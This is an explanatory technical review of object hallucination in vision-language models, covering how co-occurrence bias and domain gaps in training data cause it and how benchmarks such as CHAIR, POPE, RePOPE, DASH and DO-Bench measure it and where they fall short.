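# Knowledge-driven hallucination in vision-language models: object co-occurrence bias and domain gaps in training data

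## What knowledge-driven hallucination is and why it arises

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all accept images, and outside researchers can study the internals of open models such as LLaVA and the Qwen-VL series. People use these systems to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about camera footage. A well-known fault of theirs is object hallucination, in which a model names an object that is not in the image or says it is present when asked. Given a photograph of a plate and a knife on a table, a model may also describe a fork.

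A knowledge-driven hallucination is an output that contradicts the input because what the model learned in training outweighs the evidence in front of it. For example, forks usually lie next to plates, so a model trained on many images of laid tables may report a fork where the image shows only a plate. Two conditions lead to such errors. Co-occurrence bias is the tendency to report an object because it often appeared in training together with objects that are present. A domain gap is a difference between the images and object combinations in training and those the model encounters in use, as when a model that learned from restaurant tables is shown a canteen where everyone eats with a spoon. The two are closely related, because object combinations learned in training can mislead the model when they no longer hold in use.

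### The parts of a model

Most open models consist of an image encoder, a connector, a language model and an output layer, in that order. The encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what is there. The connector, usually a small neural network, converts those vectors into the format the language model takes. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a two-layer network compresses each 2×2 block of visual features into a single visual token, which takes up as much of the language model's input as a word or a piece of a word. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors then enter the language model's context like any other token embedding, and the model draws on pictures and words together as it generates text.

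*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) formalizes how a vision-language model turns an image into text. The encoder V turns an image I into features, E = V(I). The connector W maps them to embeddings, H⁰ = W·E. The language model joins these to the embeddings of the text and passes the sequence through its L layers. The output layer converts the last token's vector at layer L into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

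Nothing in this chain forces the answer to depend on the image. Without the image vectors, the language model still computes a probability for every possible next word, and "fork" will get a high probability after "a plate, a knife and a". The probability a model gives an answer from the text alone is its language prior.

### Where object statistics enter

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, described training in three steps, an outline that still holds. Developers train an image encoder and a language model separately, align the two on image-caption pairs, and then apply visual instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example dialogues to follow requests about images. As an example of current proportions, *VIVAS* (2026) reports that a model from September 2026 went through two phases of pretraining for the language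 model alone, then 1.8 trillion tokens of foundational multimodal pretraining, about 4 billion tokens of instruction tuning, and about 0.2 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers.

A language model learns which objects go together during text pretraining, before it sees any images, because sentences about dinner mention plates and forks together. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, trace the language prior to this stage. They argue that the language model's own pretraining uses far more data and computing power than the training that follows, so memorised textual patterns tend to outweigh what the image shows. Their example is a model that calls a green banana yellow. Multimodal pretraining on the scale of *VIVAS* may narrow the imbalance, though its data also include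 plain text.

It would be natural to treat the image encoder as a neutral eye and blame language for the rest. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found otherwise. They studied CLIP, a type of encoder that OpenAI introduced in 2021 and that learns by matching images to their captions. For pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs, they computed the pointwise mutual information,

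PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would produce. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object next to some companion, and had CLIP classify the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the most strongly associated 5% of pairs than for the least associated 5%. A broom is harder for CLIP to recognise beside something that brooms rarely accompany, however common brooms are. An image generator might itself draw odd pairs badly, a limitation the two authors concede, but pasting small (also generated) objects into real photographs still produced a gap of 10 points. The pattern carried over to LLaVA-1.5 models with such encoders, so part of the bias is already in the visual vectors when the language model receives them.

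During multimodal pretraining, the model learns to predict captions word by word. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If four in five captions for a certain kind of table mention a fork, training rewards a probability near 80%, whether the model arrives at it by detecting forks or by detecting tables.

Visual instruction tuning adds a narrower set of statistics. As Li and colleagues pointed out, most instruction datasets in 2023 were built from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with captions and labels for 80 object categories. A few categories make up much of the dataset, and groups of objects such as laptop, mouse and keyboard often appear together. Text-only language models had also written many of the example answers. These answers were long and could contain details with no basis in the image, which the vision-language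 model then learned as correct. InstructBLIP, which was trained on shorter instructions from a wide range of public datasets, hallucinated less, and Li and colleagues suggest this training data as a possible reason. Instruction data have broadened since, but the *VIVAS* recipe still uses an automatic pipeline to rewrite and expand the answers in open datasets. Its reinforcement learning includes grounding and detection tasks, where the model has to locate an object. In principle, these tasks counteract the statistics, because drawing a box around an absent fork is an error even if forks are common in the training data.

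Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that the accumulated bias sits mainly in the model's output layer. When the model captioned an image containing a remote, a bed and a person, this layer gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop", both absent, than to words for absent objects that seldom accompany a remote. The researchers also trained simple linear classifiers on the model's internal vectors to detect whether an object was present. These were right about 95% of the time even late in the network, while the model's own yes-or-no answers were right about 81% of the time.

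That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data support. A classifier trained for one kind of question has a simpler task than an output layer that serves the whole vocabulary, and the model does not always use the information that a classifier can extract. Long and colleagues compared internal vectors with and without the image, layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image's effect on the vectors for questions that need it becomes distinctive only at around layers 18 to 20. The size of the effect after that point correlates with whether the answer is correct (a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.15 for the earlier layers). Their method sorts questions by whether removing the image changes the answer, which guarantees some late divergence. Still, the result implicates the later layers of the language model as well as the output layer.

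### What the terms cover

The term "knowledge-driven hallucination" comes from research that did not involve images. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models written descriptions and event logs of business processes, such as handling a sales order, and had them produce a formal process model from each. Some inputs followed standard practice, while others reversed the steps or shuffled the labels. The language models often produced a process model closer to the standard process than to the one in the input. There were clear cases of this for 27 of the 80 conflicting descriptions and 20 of the 80 conflicting event logs. Instructing the language models to disregard background knowledge reduced these counts to 13 and 10.

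The term can be extended to images because the input again conflicts with a regularity the model has learned. The fit is imperfect, though, because a sentence reaches a language model intact, while a picture first passes through an encoder that is already biased towards familiar pairs. This makes it harder to tell with an image whether the model overrode the evidence or never received it.

"Language prior" is a narrower term that names only one cause of hallucination. A model could also hallucinate a fork because of its encoder, with little influence from text. Long and colleagues treat the language prior as a latent property with no gold-standard measurement, which researchers approximate by removing the image and examining the model's answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider term, "textual priors", which covers both the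 question's phrasing and memorised world knowledge. For example, the question "What is the fork made of?" suggests that there is a fork, regardless of the image.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of images that conflict with common sense, introduced the related term "commonsense-driven hallucination" for cases such as a model counting five fingers on a hand that visibly has six. It distinguishes these cases from object hallucination because the evidence is in the image but the model reverts to what is normal. Both belong under knowledge-driven hallucination. In the fork example, the model adds an expected object that is absent, whereas in the hand example it omits an unexpected feature that is present. A model may overlook an incongruous object, one that is present in a scene where it is not expected, for the same reason.

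### The fork example in odds

Invented numbers make the mechanism plain. Suppose forks appear in 80% of the training scenes that contain a plate. Before the model takes any other evidence into account, the odds of a fork are 4:1. Now it receives a photograph of a plate in which the evidence at the edge of the table is three times likelier if there is no fork. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the evidence:

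4:1 × 1:3 = 4:3, or a probability of 4/7 ≈ 57%.

So the model outputs "fork". On photographs like those in its training data, with this evidence, that answer is right 57% of the time and a hallucination 43% of the time. The hallucinations don't come from a malfunction, since "fork" is the best single answer available. The evidence would have to be more than four times likelier without a fork than with one to overturn that answer.

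Take the same model to a region where forks appear in only 20% of plate scenes. The odds there start at 1:4, and the correct calculation is

1:4 × 1:3 = 1:12, or 1/13 ≈ 8%.

The model's weights still hold the 4:1 ratio, however, so it still arrives at 57% and outputs "fork", which is now wrong about 92% of the time. Only the frequency of forks in the world has changed, not the picture or the model. The 4:1 ratio in the weights is the co-occurrence bias, and it is now false because of a domain gap.

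A new domain can also weaken the visual evidence. If the encoder handles unfamiliar crockery or lighting so badly that its evidence is equally likely with and without a fork, the model's estimate depends on the prior alone and is 80%. The model might also count the prior twice, since the encoder and the language model can both learn that forks go with plates. Applying the same 4:1 twice would give odds of 16:3, or 84%, which would be too high even for the training scenes. These figures illustrate only the direction of the error, because real networks do not hold a single prior that a researcher could read off.

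### Absent objects with other causes

A caption can mention an absent fork for reasons unrelated to plates. The usual metrics, CHAIR for captions and POPE for yes-or-no questions, count absent objects without identifying why the model named them. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides hallucinations by cause into three types: co-occurrence, similarity and uncertainty. In a co-occurrence error, the model names an object because it expects to find it with others in the image, as above. In a similarity error, the model misreads the visual evidence, for instance by mistaking a slotted spoon for a fork. In an uncertainty error, the model gives a definite answer that the image can't settle, for instance when glare covers half the table or the question is which city the photograph was taken in.

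The test of this division used 500 MSCOCO photographs. For the co-occurrence set, GPT-5 proposed objects likely to accompany those in each caption, and an image generator edited the scene accordingly. Small random edits produced the similarity set. A model scored on a pair only if it answered correctly for both the original and the edited picture. Another 100 questions could not be answered from the image, and six language models judged how much doubt each reply expressed, giving a total score out of 100. Results for three of the sixteen systems, all from 2025, show how performance differs between the types.

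| Model | Co-occurrence pairs correct | Similarity pairs correct | Doubt expressed where the image gives no answer (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 83% | 89% | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 76% | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 63% | 70 |

Guessing seems to be a separate failing, because the system that did best on the image pairs expressed much less doubt than the one that did worst of these three. The case for separating co-occurrence from similarity is weaker, since those two scores largely rise and fall together across all sixteen models. Perhaps this is because the labels record how the researchers edited the picture, and a random edit does not guarantee a look-alike.

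He and colleagues are also inconsistent about what reduces co-occurrence errors. They credit larger and better-trained language models in their abstract, but better alignment between image and text in their conclusion. Their results favour alignment, though the evidence is mixed. A larger language model raised co-occurrence accuracy by less than 2 points in two model families and by almost 15 in a third. Training all the parameters during alignment, instead of a small added set, raised it by about 7 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 for mPLUG-Owl, another open model.

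### What context is worth

Deleting co-occurrence knowledge can prevent these errors, but it can also introduce new ones. In the fork example, the model would start from even odds and get 1:1 × 1:3 = 1:3, or a 25% chance of a fork, so it would output "no fork". This lowers the error rate from 92% to 8% where forks are rare, but raises it from 43% to 57% on the training scenes, because most of those tables did have a fork.

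Context also helps real models. The gap that Qu and Xie found means that models recognise an object more easily when it appears with objects it usually accompanies. They also report that LLaVA answers "yes" more readily when the objects in a question often occur together, and describe this as happening regardless of the image. But they measured this only on questions whose true answer was "yes", where a bias towards "yes" and better recognition would both produce more "yes" answers. On yes-or-no questions overall, accuracy rose with the strength of the association.

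Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, study the trade-off using pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a dog with one head and a dog with two. When a model got the altered picture wrong, its answer often matched its most likely answer without an image, as expected if the prior caused the error. Subtracting that prior preference for every picture can correct the answer about the two-headed dog, but it also weakens support for the right answer about the ordinary dog. It is better to replace a false prior with the true one, 4:1 with 1:4, but that requires knowing how common forks are where the model will be used, which a single photograph does not show.

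## Measuring how often a model names absent objects

The first step in diagnosing a model is to count its errors. CHAIR counts them in the captions the model writes, and POPE counts them in its answers to questions about particular objects. Most newer tests are variations on one of these two, so it helps to know what each one counts and when the count is inaccurate.

### Counting in captions: CHAIR

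*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR because the caption metrics of the time could favor captions that named absent objects. Those metrics compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same image. For a photograph of a woman talking on a phone, one model's caption included a bench that wasn't there but scored 0.87 on the popular CIDEr metric, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54.

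CHAIR compares objects instead of wording:

1. Split the caption into words and put each word in the singular.
2. Map the words to the 80 MSCOCO categories with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as "person". Compounds such as "hot dog" need special treatment, or they would count as a dog.
3. List the objects that are in the image, using both the MSCOCO labels and the captions that people wrote for it, after putting those captions through steps 1 and 2.
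4. Count every mentioned object that is not on this list as absent.
5. Compute two rates over all the captions:

CHAIR_I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

Step 3 uses two sources because each misses some objects. MSCOCO's only table category is "dining table", so its labels leave out coffee tables, which people simply call "tables". People also leave out many objects when they describe a scene. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave rates that were too high.

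Suppose a model captions four photographs.

| Caption | Objects counted | Absent from the image |
|---|---|---|
| A knife and a fork next to a bowl | knife, fork, bowl | fork |
| A man with a laptop, a mouse and a keyboard | person, laptop, mouse, keyboard | mouse, keyboard |
| A dog on a sofa | dog, couch | none |
| A red bus | bus | none |

Three of the ten objects mentioned in the captions are absent, so CHAIR_I is 3/10 = 0.30. Two of the four captions contain an absent object, so CHAIR_S is 2/4 = 0.50. If the first caption had also mentioned a plate, neither figure would change, because MSCOCO has no category for plates. CHAIR also doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can lower both figures by mentioning only the objects it identifies with the highest confidence.

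The captioning models of 2018, which were small networks trained on MSCOCO itself, named an absent object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested four of them on a split of MSCOCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never occur in the training captions. CHAIR_S rose for three of them, for example from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown. It did not rise for the fourth, which relied on an object detector that had already been trained on the test images.

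### Asking about one object at a time: POPE

Li and colleagues found CHAIR unstable when they applied it to the first vision-language models in 2023, and proposed POPE as a replacement. It asks yes-or-no questions, which need no parsing of captions. They built the standard version in four steps:

1. Take 500 images from MSCOCO's validation set, each with several labelled objects.
2. For each image, ask about three objects that the labels list, in the form "Is there a fork in the image?" The right answer is "yes".
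3. Ask the same question about three objects that the labels do not list. The right answer is "no".
4. Score all 3,000 answers against the labels.

There are three settings, which differ only in how step 3 picks the absent objects. The random setting draws them from all the unlisted categories. The popular setting takes the most frequent categories in the whole dataset, and the adversarial setting takes those that most often occur with the objects in the image. For a photograph of a laptop, an adversarial question might be about a mouse.

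The main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Li and colleagues also reported accuracy and how often the model answered "yes". Half the objects asked about are present, so the model should answer "yes" 50% of the time. The table gives their results in per cent, first for the random setting and then for the adversarial one.

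| Model (2023) | Accuracy | F1 | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89 → 74 | 89 → 78 | 55 → 69 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78 → 67 | 79 → 71 | 55 → 67 |
| LLaVA | 54 → 51 | 69 → 67 | 95 → 99 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53 → 51 | 68 → 67 | 96 → 99 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50 → 50 | 67 → 67 | 100 → 100 |

The last three models answered "yes" to almost everything. A program that always outputs "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. An F1 in the high sixties can therefore mean that the model did not distinguish present objects from absent ones at all, so any POPE score should appear with the share of "yes" answers.

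The drop in score from the random to the adversarial setting gives a first measure of co-occurrence bias. Both settings use the same images and the same questions about present objects, so the drop must come from the choice of absent objects. The published figures for InstructBLIP imply that it answered "yes" to 16% of the questions about absent objects in the random setting, 31% in the popular setting and 45% in the adversarial setting.

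That reading needs some care. Objects that occur with everything, such as people and chairs, are also frequent overall, so part of the rise reflects frequency and not association. The popular setting helps to separate the two, and on these numbers about half of InstructBLIP's rise had already occurred there. For a model that always answers "yes", the fall is close to zero whatever its biases, because its accuracy can hardly go below 50%. (Li and colleagues also compared hallucinated objects with MSCOCO frequencies directly, using a hit ratio.)

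Li and colleagues found little sign of conflict between answers to such questions and captions in the two models that gave a reasonable balance of "yes" and "no" answers. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five.

### Wording and length

Small changes in the request caused the instability that led to POPE. mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR_S was 25.4% when Li and colleagues asked it to "Generate a short caption of the image" and 76.8% when they asked it to "Provide a brief description of the given image".

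Much of this is an effect of length, since the average caption grew from 36 to 99 words and each additional object is another chance for an error. If one mentioned object in ten is absent, and the errors are independent, a caption that mentions three objects contains an error 27% of the time and a caption that mentions ten contains one 65% of the time. But mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR_I also doubled, from 14.8% to 30.2%, so a larger share of the objects mentioned in the longer captions were absent. This fits the observation in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) that hallucinations tend to come later in a caption than correct mentions. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words for either request, and its CHAIR_S barely changed (3.7% and 3.4%). CHAIR figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the request was the same and the captions were of similar length.

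Li and colleagues presented POPE as the stable alternative to CHAIR, but their comparison on LLaVA is weak evidence for this. LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across four phrasings of the question, while its CHAIR_I had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across four phrasings of the request. But LLaVA was one of the models that answered "yes" to almost every question. Its four F1 scores ranged from 66.7% to 68.7%, close to the score for always answering "yes", which stays the same however the question is phrased.

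Recent models do react to how a question is worded. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs an object in each of 258 MSCOCO images with an absent look-alike, such as a newspaper with a magazine. On average, ten models recognised the present object 97% of the time, and rejected the look-alike 78% of the time when asked simply whether it was there. They rejected it only 44% of the time when the question assumed it was there, for instance by asking where in the picture it was. When the same loaded questions were about a randomly chosen absent object, the models rejected it 73% of the time, so the resemblance and the wording both contributed to the errors.

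In the five models that could answer with or without reasoning first, turning reasoning on lowered the rejection rate for loaded questions about look-alike objects from 61% to 40%. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the ten models without reasoning, fell from 75% to 37%. Its lead is somewhat suspect because the same model had picked the object pairs. In He and colleagues' terms, these are similarity errors more than co-occurrence errors. But they suggest that models do better when asked directly, "Is there a fork in the image?", and that a model with a good POPE score may still describe a fork to a user who assumes there is one.

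Researchers can also score a "yes" in different ways. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes four methods of extracting the answer, including searching the generated text for the words "yes" and "no". The audit could not establish which method was used for any of the published baselines it surveyed. Some models also don't always give a usable answer. When Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, ran POPE on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it gave valid replies for only 77.5% of the images.

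### Mentions that are not claims

CHAIR treats every mention of an object as a claim that the object is there. Hsu and colleagues point out four kinds of mention that make no such claim. The word may appear in a denial ("no cars are visible"), a guess ("possibly a remote control"), a description of what something else is for ("a bench for people to sit on") or a description of a picture ("a painting of a ship"). They collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five open models and had GPT-4o label how each one was used. Two human annotators who checked a sample of 250 agreed with its labels about 91% of the time. CHAIR counted roughly half of the mentions that did not claim an object was there as hallucinations.

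This hardly mattered for older models such as LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023. Non-claims made up 1.3% of its object mentions, and 28.2% of its actual claims were false. In four newer models, non-claims made up 4% to 5% of mentions, and 5.7% to 8.9% of claims were false. Multiplying out the rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggests that over a third of the mentions CHAIR flags in its captions are not hallucinations, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. A developer could improve such a model's CHAIR score just by training it to hedge less.

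Having a language model judge the caption solves only part of the problem. THRONE, a metric that uses a language model to determine whether a caption implies that each object is present, almost never counted denials as hallucinations for four of the five models. But it did count more than half of the hedged mentions as hallucinations, and more than half of the mentions of pictures of objects.

The fall from 28% to under 9% is still among the clearest evidence that open models have improved, because all five models captioned MSCOCO images with the same prompt and length limit. The absolute levels may be too high, because Hsu and colleagues relied only on the MSCOCO labels to decide which objects were present, which Rohrbach and colleagues had warned against. For the four newer models, CHAIR, which also accepts objects named in human captions, flagged only 64% to 74% of the claims that Hsu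 and colleagues had counted as false. Some of the rest were probably real objects that had no label.

### Wrong labels

Errors in the MSCOCO labels carry over to both metrics. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected some of POPE's answers, including a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The typical mistake was confusing similar objects, such as labelling a scooter as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, usually because the original annotators had missed something small, like a person behind glass.

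Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table shows five of them, ranked by F1 averaged over the three settings.

| Model | Rank on POPE (F1) | Rank on RePOPE (F1) | Answered "yes" on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 (90.1%) | 10 (91.3%) | 54% |
| Ovis2-8B | 2 (90.0%) | 3 (94.1%) | 46% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 (89.9%) | 1 (94.2%) | 46% |
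| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 (88.7%) | 2 (94.1%) | 44% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 (87.4%) | 4 (92.9%) | 41% |

The models that moved up answered "yes" less often. With the old labels, a model gained credit for calling a scooter a motorcycle and lost credit for getting it right, so the labelling errors favoured models that tend to answer "yes". The original ranking was also fragile, since less than three points separated first place from fourteenth, even before accounting for sampling error.

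Label errors also inflate measures of co-occurrence bias. An object labelled absent is more likely to be in the picture, perhaps half hidden, if it usually appears with the other objects there. In the adversarial setting, 2.2% of the objects labelled absent were present and 7.3% were ambiguous, compared with 0.3% and 1.3% in the random setting. InternVL2.5-26B gave 301 more false "yes" answers in the adversarial setting than in the random one with the old labels, and 206 more with the new ones. For Ovis2-8B, the difference fell from 110 to 69. Correcting the labels therefore removed roughly a third of the apparent co-occurrence bias in these two models.

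### Looking for errors outside MSCOCO

Even when the labels are correct, a model whose instruction data came from MSCOCO, as many models' did, can score well on MSCOCO images despite a strong bias. POPE takes its images from the validation set, which developers are supposed to keep out of training, but outsiders can't verify this for a model whose training data are secret. Even if no test images leaked into training, they have much the same object statistics as the training images. A model biased towards reporting a keyboard beside a laptop will therefore usually be right on them, just as the model with the 4:1 prior was usually right on its own training scenes.

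Augustin and colleagues went looking for failures on the open web. Their method, DASH, starts from the name of an object and looks for real photographs without that object in which a given model nevertheless reports it. One variant has a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might be misleading. The other turns those descriptions into images and adjusts them to minimise

L = −log p_model("yes" | image) − log(1 − p_detector(object | image)),

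so that the vision-language model tends towards "yes" while a separate object detector finds nothing. The resulting descriptions or images serve as search queries in ReLAION-5B, a web-scale image collection. DASH keeps the photographs that fool the model and in which the detector finds no such object, retrieves more photographs like them to check that the error is systematic, and groups them into clusters.

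For 380 object categories and three open models, this produced more than 19,000 clusters with about 950,000 images. Many clusters reflect simple associations. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in photographs of water cannons, a cello in photographs of sheet music, and a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in photographs of mountainsides. Others are harder to explain, such as its reports of leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist. A co-occurrence table for 80 categories could not have predicted most of these errors, since the triggers are often not among the categories.

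When the researchers inspected a sample of PaliGemma's images, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. They also inspected PaliGemma's "yes" answers that POPE counted as false, and found that the object was present in 25.5% of cases and that 22.6% were ambiguous.

The images also produced false "yes" answers in models that were not used in the search, at rates that depended on both the language model and the image encoder. Photographs found for PaliGemma using DASH-generated text produced a false "yes" 49% of the time in a LLaVA-NeXT model built on the language model Vicuna, and 26% of the time in one built on Llama 3 with the same image encoder and training procedure. In a different pair of models that shared a language model, the version with a CLIP encoder gave a false "yes" for 60% of the images on average, and the version with SigLIP, a later encoder, for 43%. The version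 with fewer false "yes" answers in each pair also missed more objects that were present, so part of the difference is a lower overall tendency to answer "yes".

Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark, DASH-B, from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL wrongly reported an object. It has 1,341 images without the object, which two people checked, and about as many with it. Three open models rejected an average of 96% of absent objects on POPE but only 49% on DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy of the four models in the main comparison, at 86.3% over both kinds of image.

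DASH-B is a stress test in which every absent-object image was chosen because it fooled two other models. Those figures therefore don't estimate how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, and a model that fails the test may be fine on most photographs. Training can also affect the results. PaliGemma had been trained on questions of the form "Is the object in the image?", and when the researchers used that phrasing on the DASH photographs, it gave a false "yes" 31% of the time, compared with an average of 72% over eleven phrasings. The model had partly learned to handle one question format, and it made more errors when the format changed.

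### Separating weak sight from strong expectation

None of these tests shows whether a model missed the visual evidence or overrode it. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two by varying one thing at a time within the same scene. They used an image model to generate 124 scenes, each containing an incongruous object, and erased from each scene an object that one would expect there. Each scene comes with ten yes-or-no questions.

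Two of the ten test sight. The question about the incongruous object stays the same, but the picture is a crop, first of the object with its neighbours and then of the object alone. With FN for the share of present objects that the model denies,

PerceptionAbility = 100 − ½ (FN_cluster + FN_crop).

The other eight use the full picture and test resistance to suggestion. Four are about the present object and four about the absent one. In each group the first question is neutral and the rest come after a statement of growing confidence, such as "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that there is no such object. If FN_0 to FN_3 are the shares of present objects denied at the four levels, their normalised area is

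A = (½FN_0 + FN_1 + FN_2 + ½FN_3) / 3.

B is the same quantity for absent objects that the model affirms, and PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½(A + B)). A model that never answered wrongly because of its prior would score 100.

| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (thinking) | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
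| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |

The models differ far more in PriorRobust than in PerceptionAbility. LLaVA-1.5 recognised about two thirds of the odd objects in close-up but accepted almost any suggestion. Increasing model size does not reliably improve PriorRobust, since InternVL2.5 scored 65.7 with 8 billion parameters and 63.8 with 78 billion.

For GPT-5.2, the remaining errors are mostly denials. When it answered "yes" it was right 98% of the time, but it denied about a fifth of the objects that were there. A test that only counts absent objects would have missed this. (The reported figures for the closed models don't quite add up. GPT-5.2's precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" to about half the questions, and the reported share is 55%.)

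Despite its name, PriorRobust is only a partial measure of resistance to co-occurrence bias. The "prior" that DO-Bench strengthens is a statement from the user, whereas co-occurrence bias is in the model's weights. A model could resist the statement "I am certain there is no umbrella" and still name absent forks when shown a table. The neutral question about the erased object comes closest to measuring co-occurrence bias, but PriorRobust combines its result with those of seven other questions. Most of the pictures are also synthetic, although a small set built from 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

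### Where current models stand

The models in DO-Bench date from around the start of 2026, and their successors may do better. Other recent tests of the same generation show mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sets of two to ten pictures, using a re-annotated version of MSCOCO to avoid the label errors. Some of the absent objects it asks about would be likely in the scene, judging by MSCOCO statistics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%, against an average of 36.1% for 29 models. These totals include questions about number, colour and position, so they measure how well a model keeps track of several pictures more than how often it names absent objects.

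*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers hallucinations of all kinds and reports overall rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.2, 29.8% for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Large closed models had a clear advantage over open ones in DO-Bench, but that advantage disappears on this test.

The widest gap between two leading models comes from CDH-Bench, the set of pictures that conflict with common sense. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 answered the benchmark's yes-or-no questions correctly for 93% of the ordinary pictures and 64% of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview showed no sign of a similar bias on those questions, scoring 88% on the ordinary pictures and 90% on the altered ones, but on multiple-choice questions it scored 89% and 82%.

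## Checking whether errors follow the training data's co-occurrence statistics

If co-occurrence bias causes a model's errors, the model should hallucinate objects that often appear in its training data alongside objects in the picture. Checking this means counting how often each pair of objects appears together in the training captions or labels, listing the objects the model hallucinates, and testing whether they form common pairs with objects in the picture more often than they would without the bias. The last step is the hardest, and most published checks do only part of it.

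### Counting the pairs

The co-occurrence matrix below uses invented counts for 1,000 training captions. Each off-diagonal cell gives the number of captions that mention both objects, and each diagonal cell gives the number that mention that object.

| | plate | fork | laptop | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plate | 400 | 320 | 20 | 10 |
| fork | 320 | 350 | 15 | 8 |
| laptop | 20 | 15 | 100 | 15 |
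| cat | 10 | 8 | 15 | 50 |

Dividing a row by its diagonal entry gives conditional probabilities. A fork appears in 320 of the 400 captions that mention a plate, so P(fork | plate) = 80%, as in the earlier example.

Conditional probabilities are still biased towards objects that are common everywhere. Of the 100 captions that mention a laptop, 20 also mention a plate and 15 mention a cat, but plates are eight times as common as cats overall. By chance, 40 of these captions would mention a plate and 5 would mention a cat. Laptops therefore appear with cats three times as often as expected by chance, and with plates half as often. Pointwise mutual information, the measure that Qu and Xie used, is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is log 3 for the cat and log 0.5 for the plate.

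The choice of which data to count also matters. Li and colleagues (2023) used MSCOCO as a stand-in for the instruction data. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) offers some evidence that instruction data affect the model. It reports that the more often two objects appear together in the data, the more entangled the model's internal vectors for them are, both after the connector and in parts of the language model. But forks also appear with plates in web captions and plain text, so a match between errors and MSCOCO's counts does not show that MSCOCO is the source. Identifying the source would require object pairs that are common in one dataset and rare in the others.

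### Listing the errors

CHAIR can list the hallucinated objects for MSCOCO images, but only within 80 categories. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, Datta and Sundararaman (2025) read 100 LLaVA captions and found that this kind of rule-based parser identified 59% of the objects mentioned. When they added a language model to the parser, it identified all of them, and 97% of the items it listed were objects.

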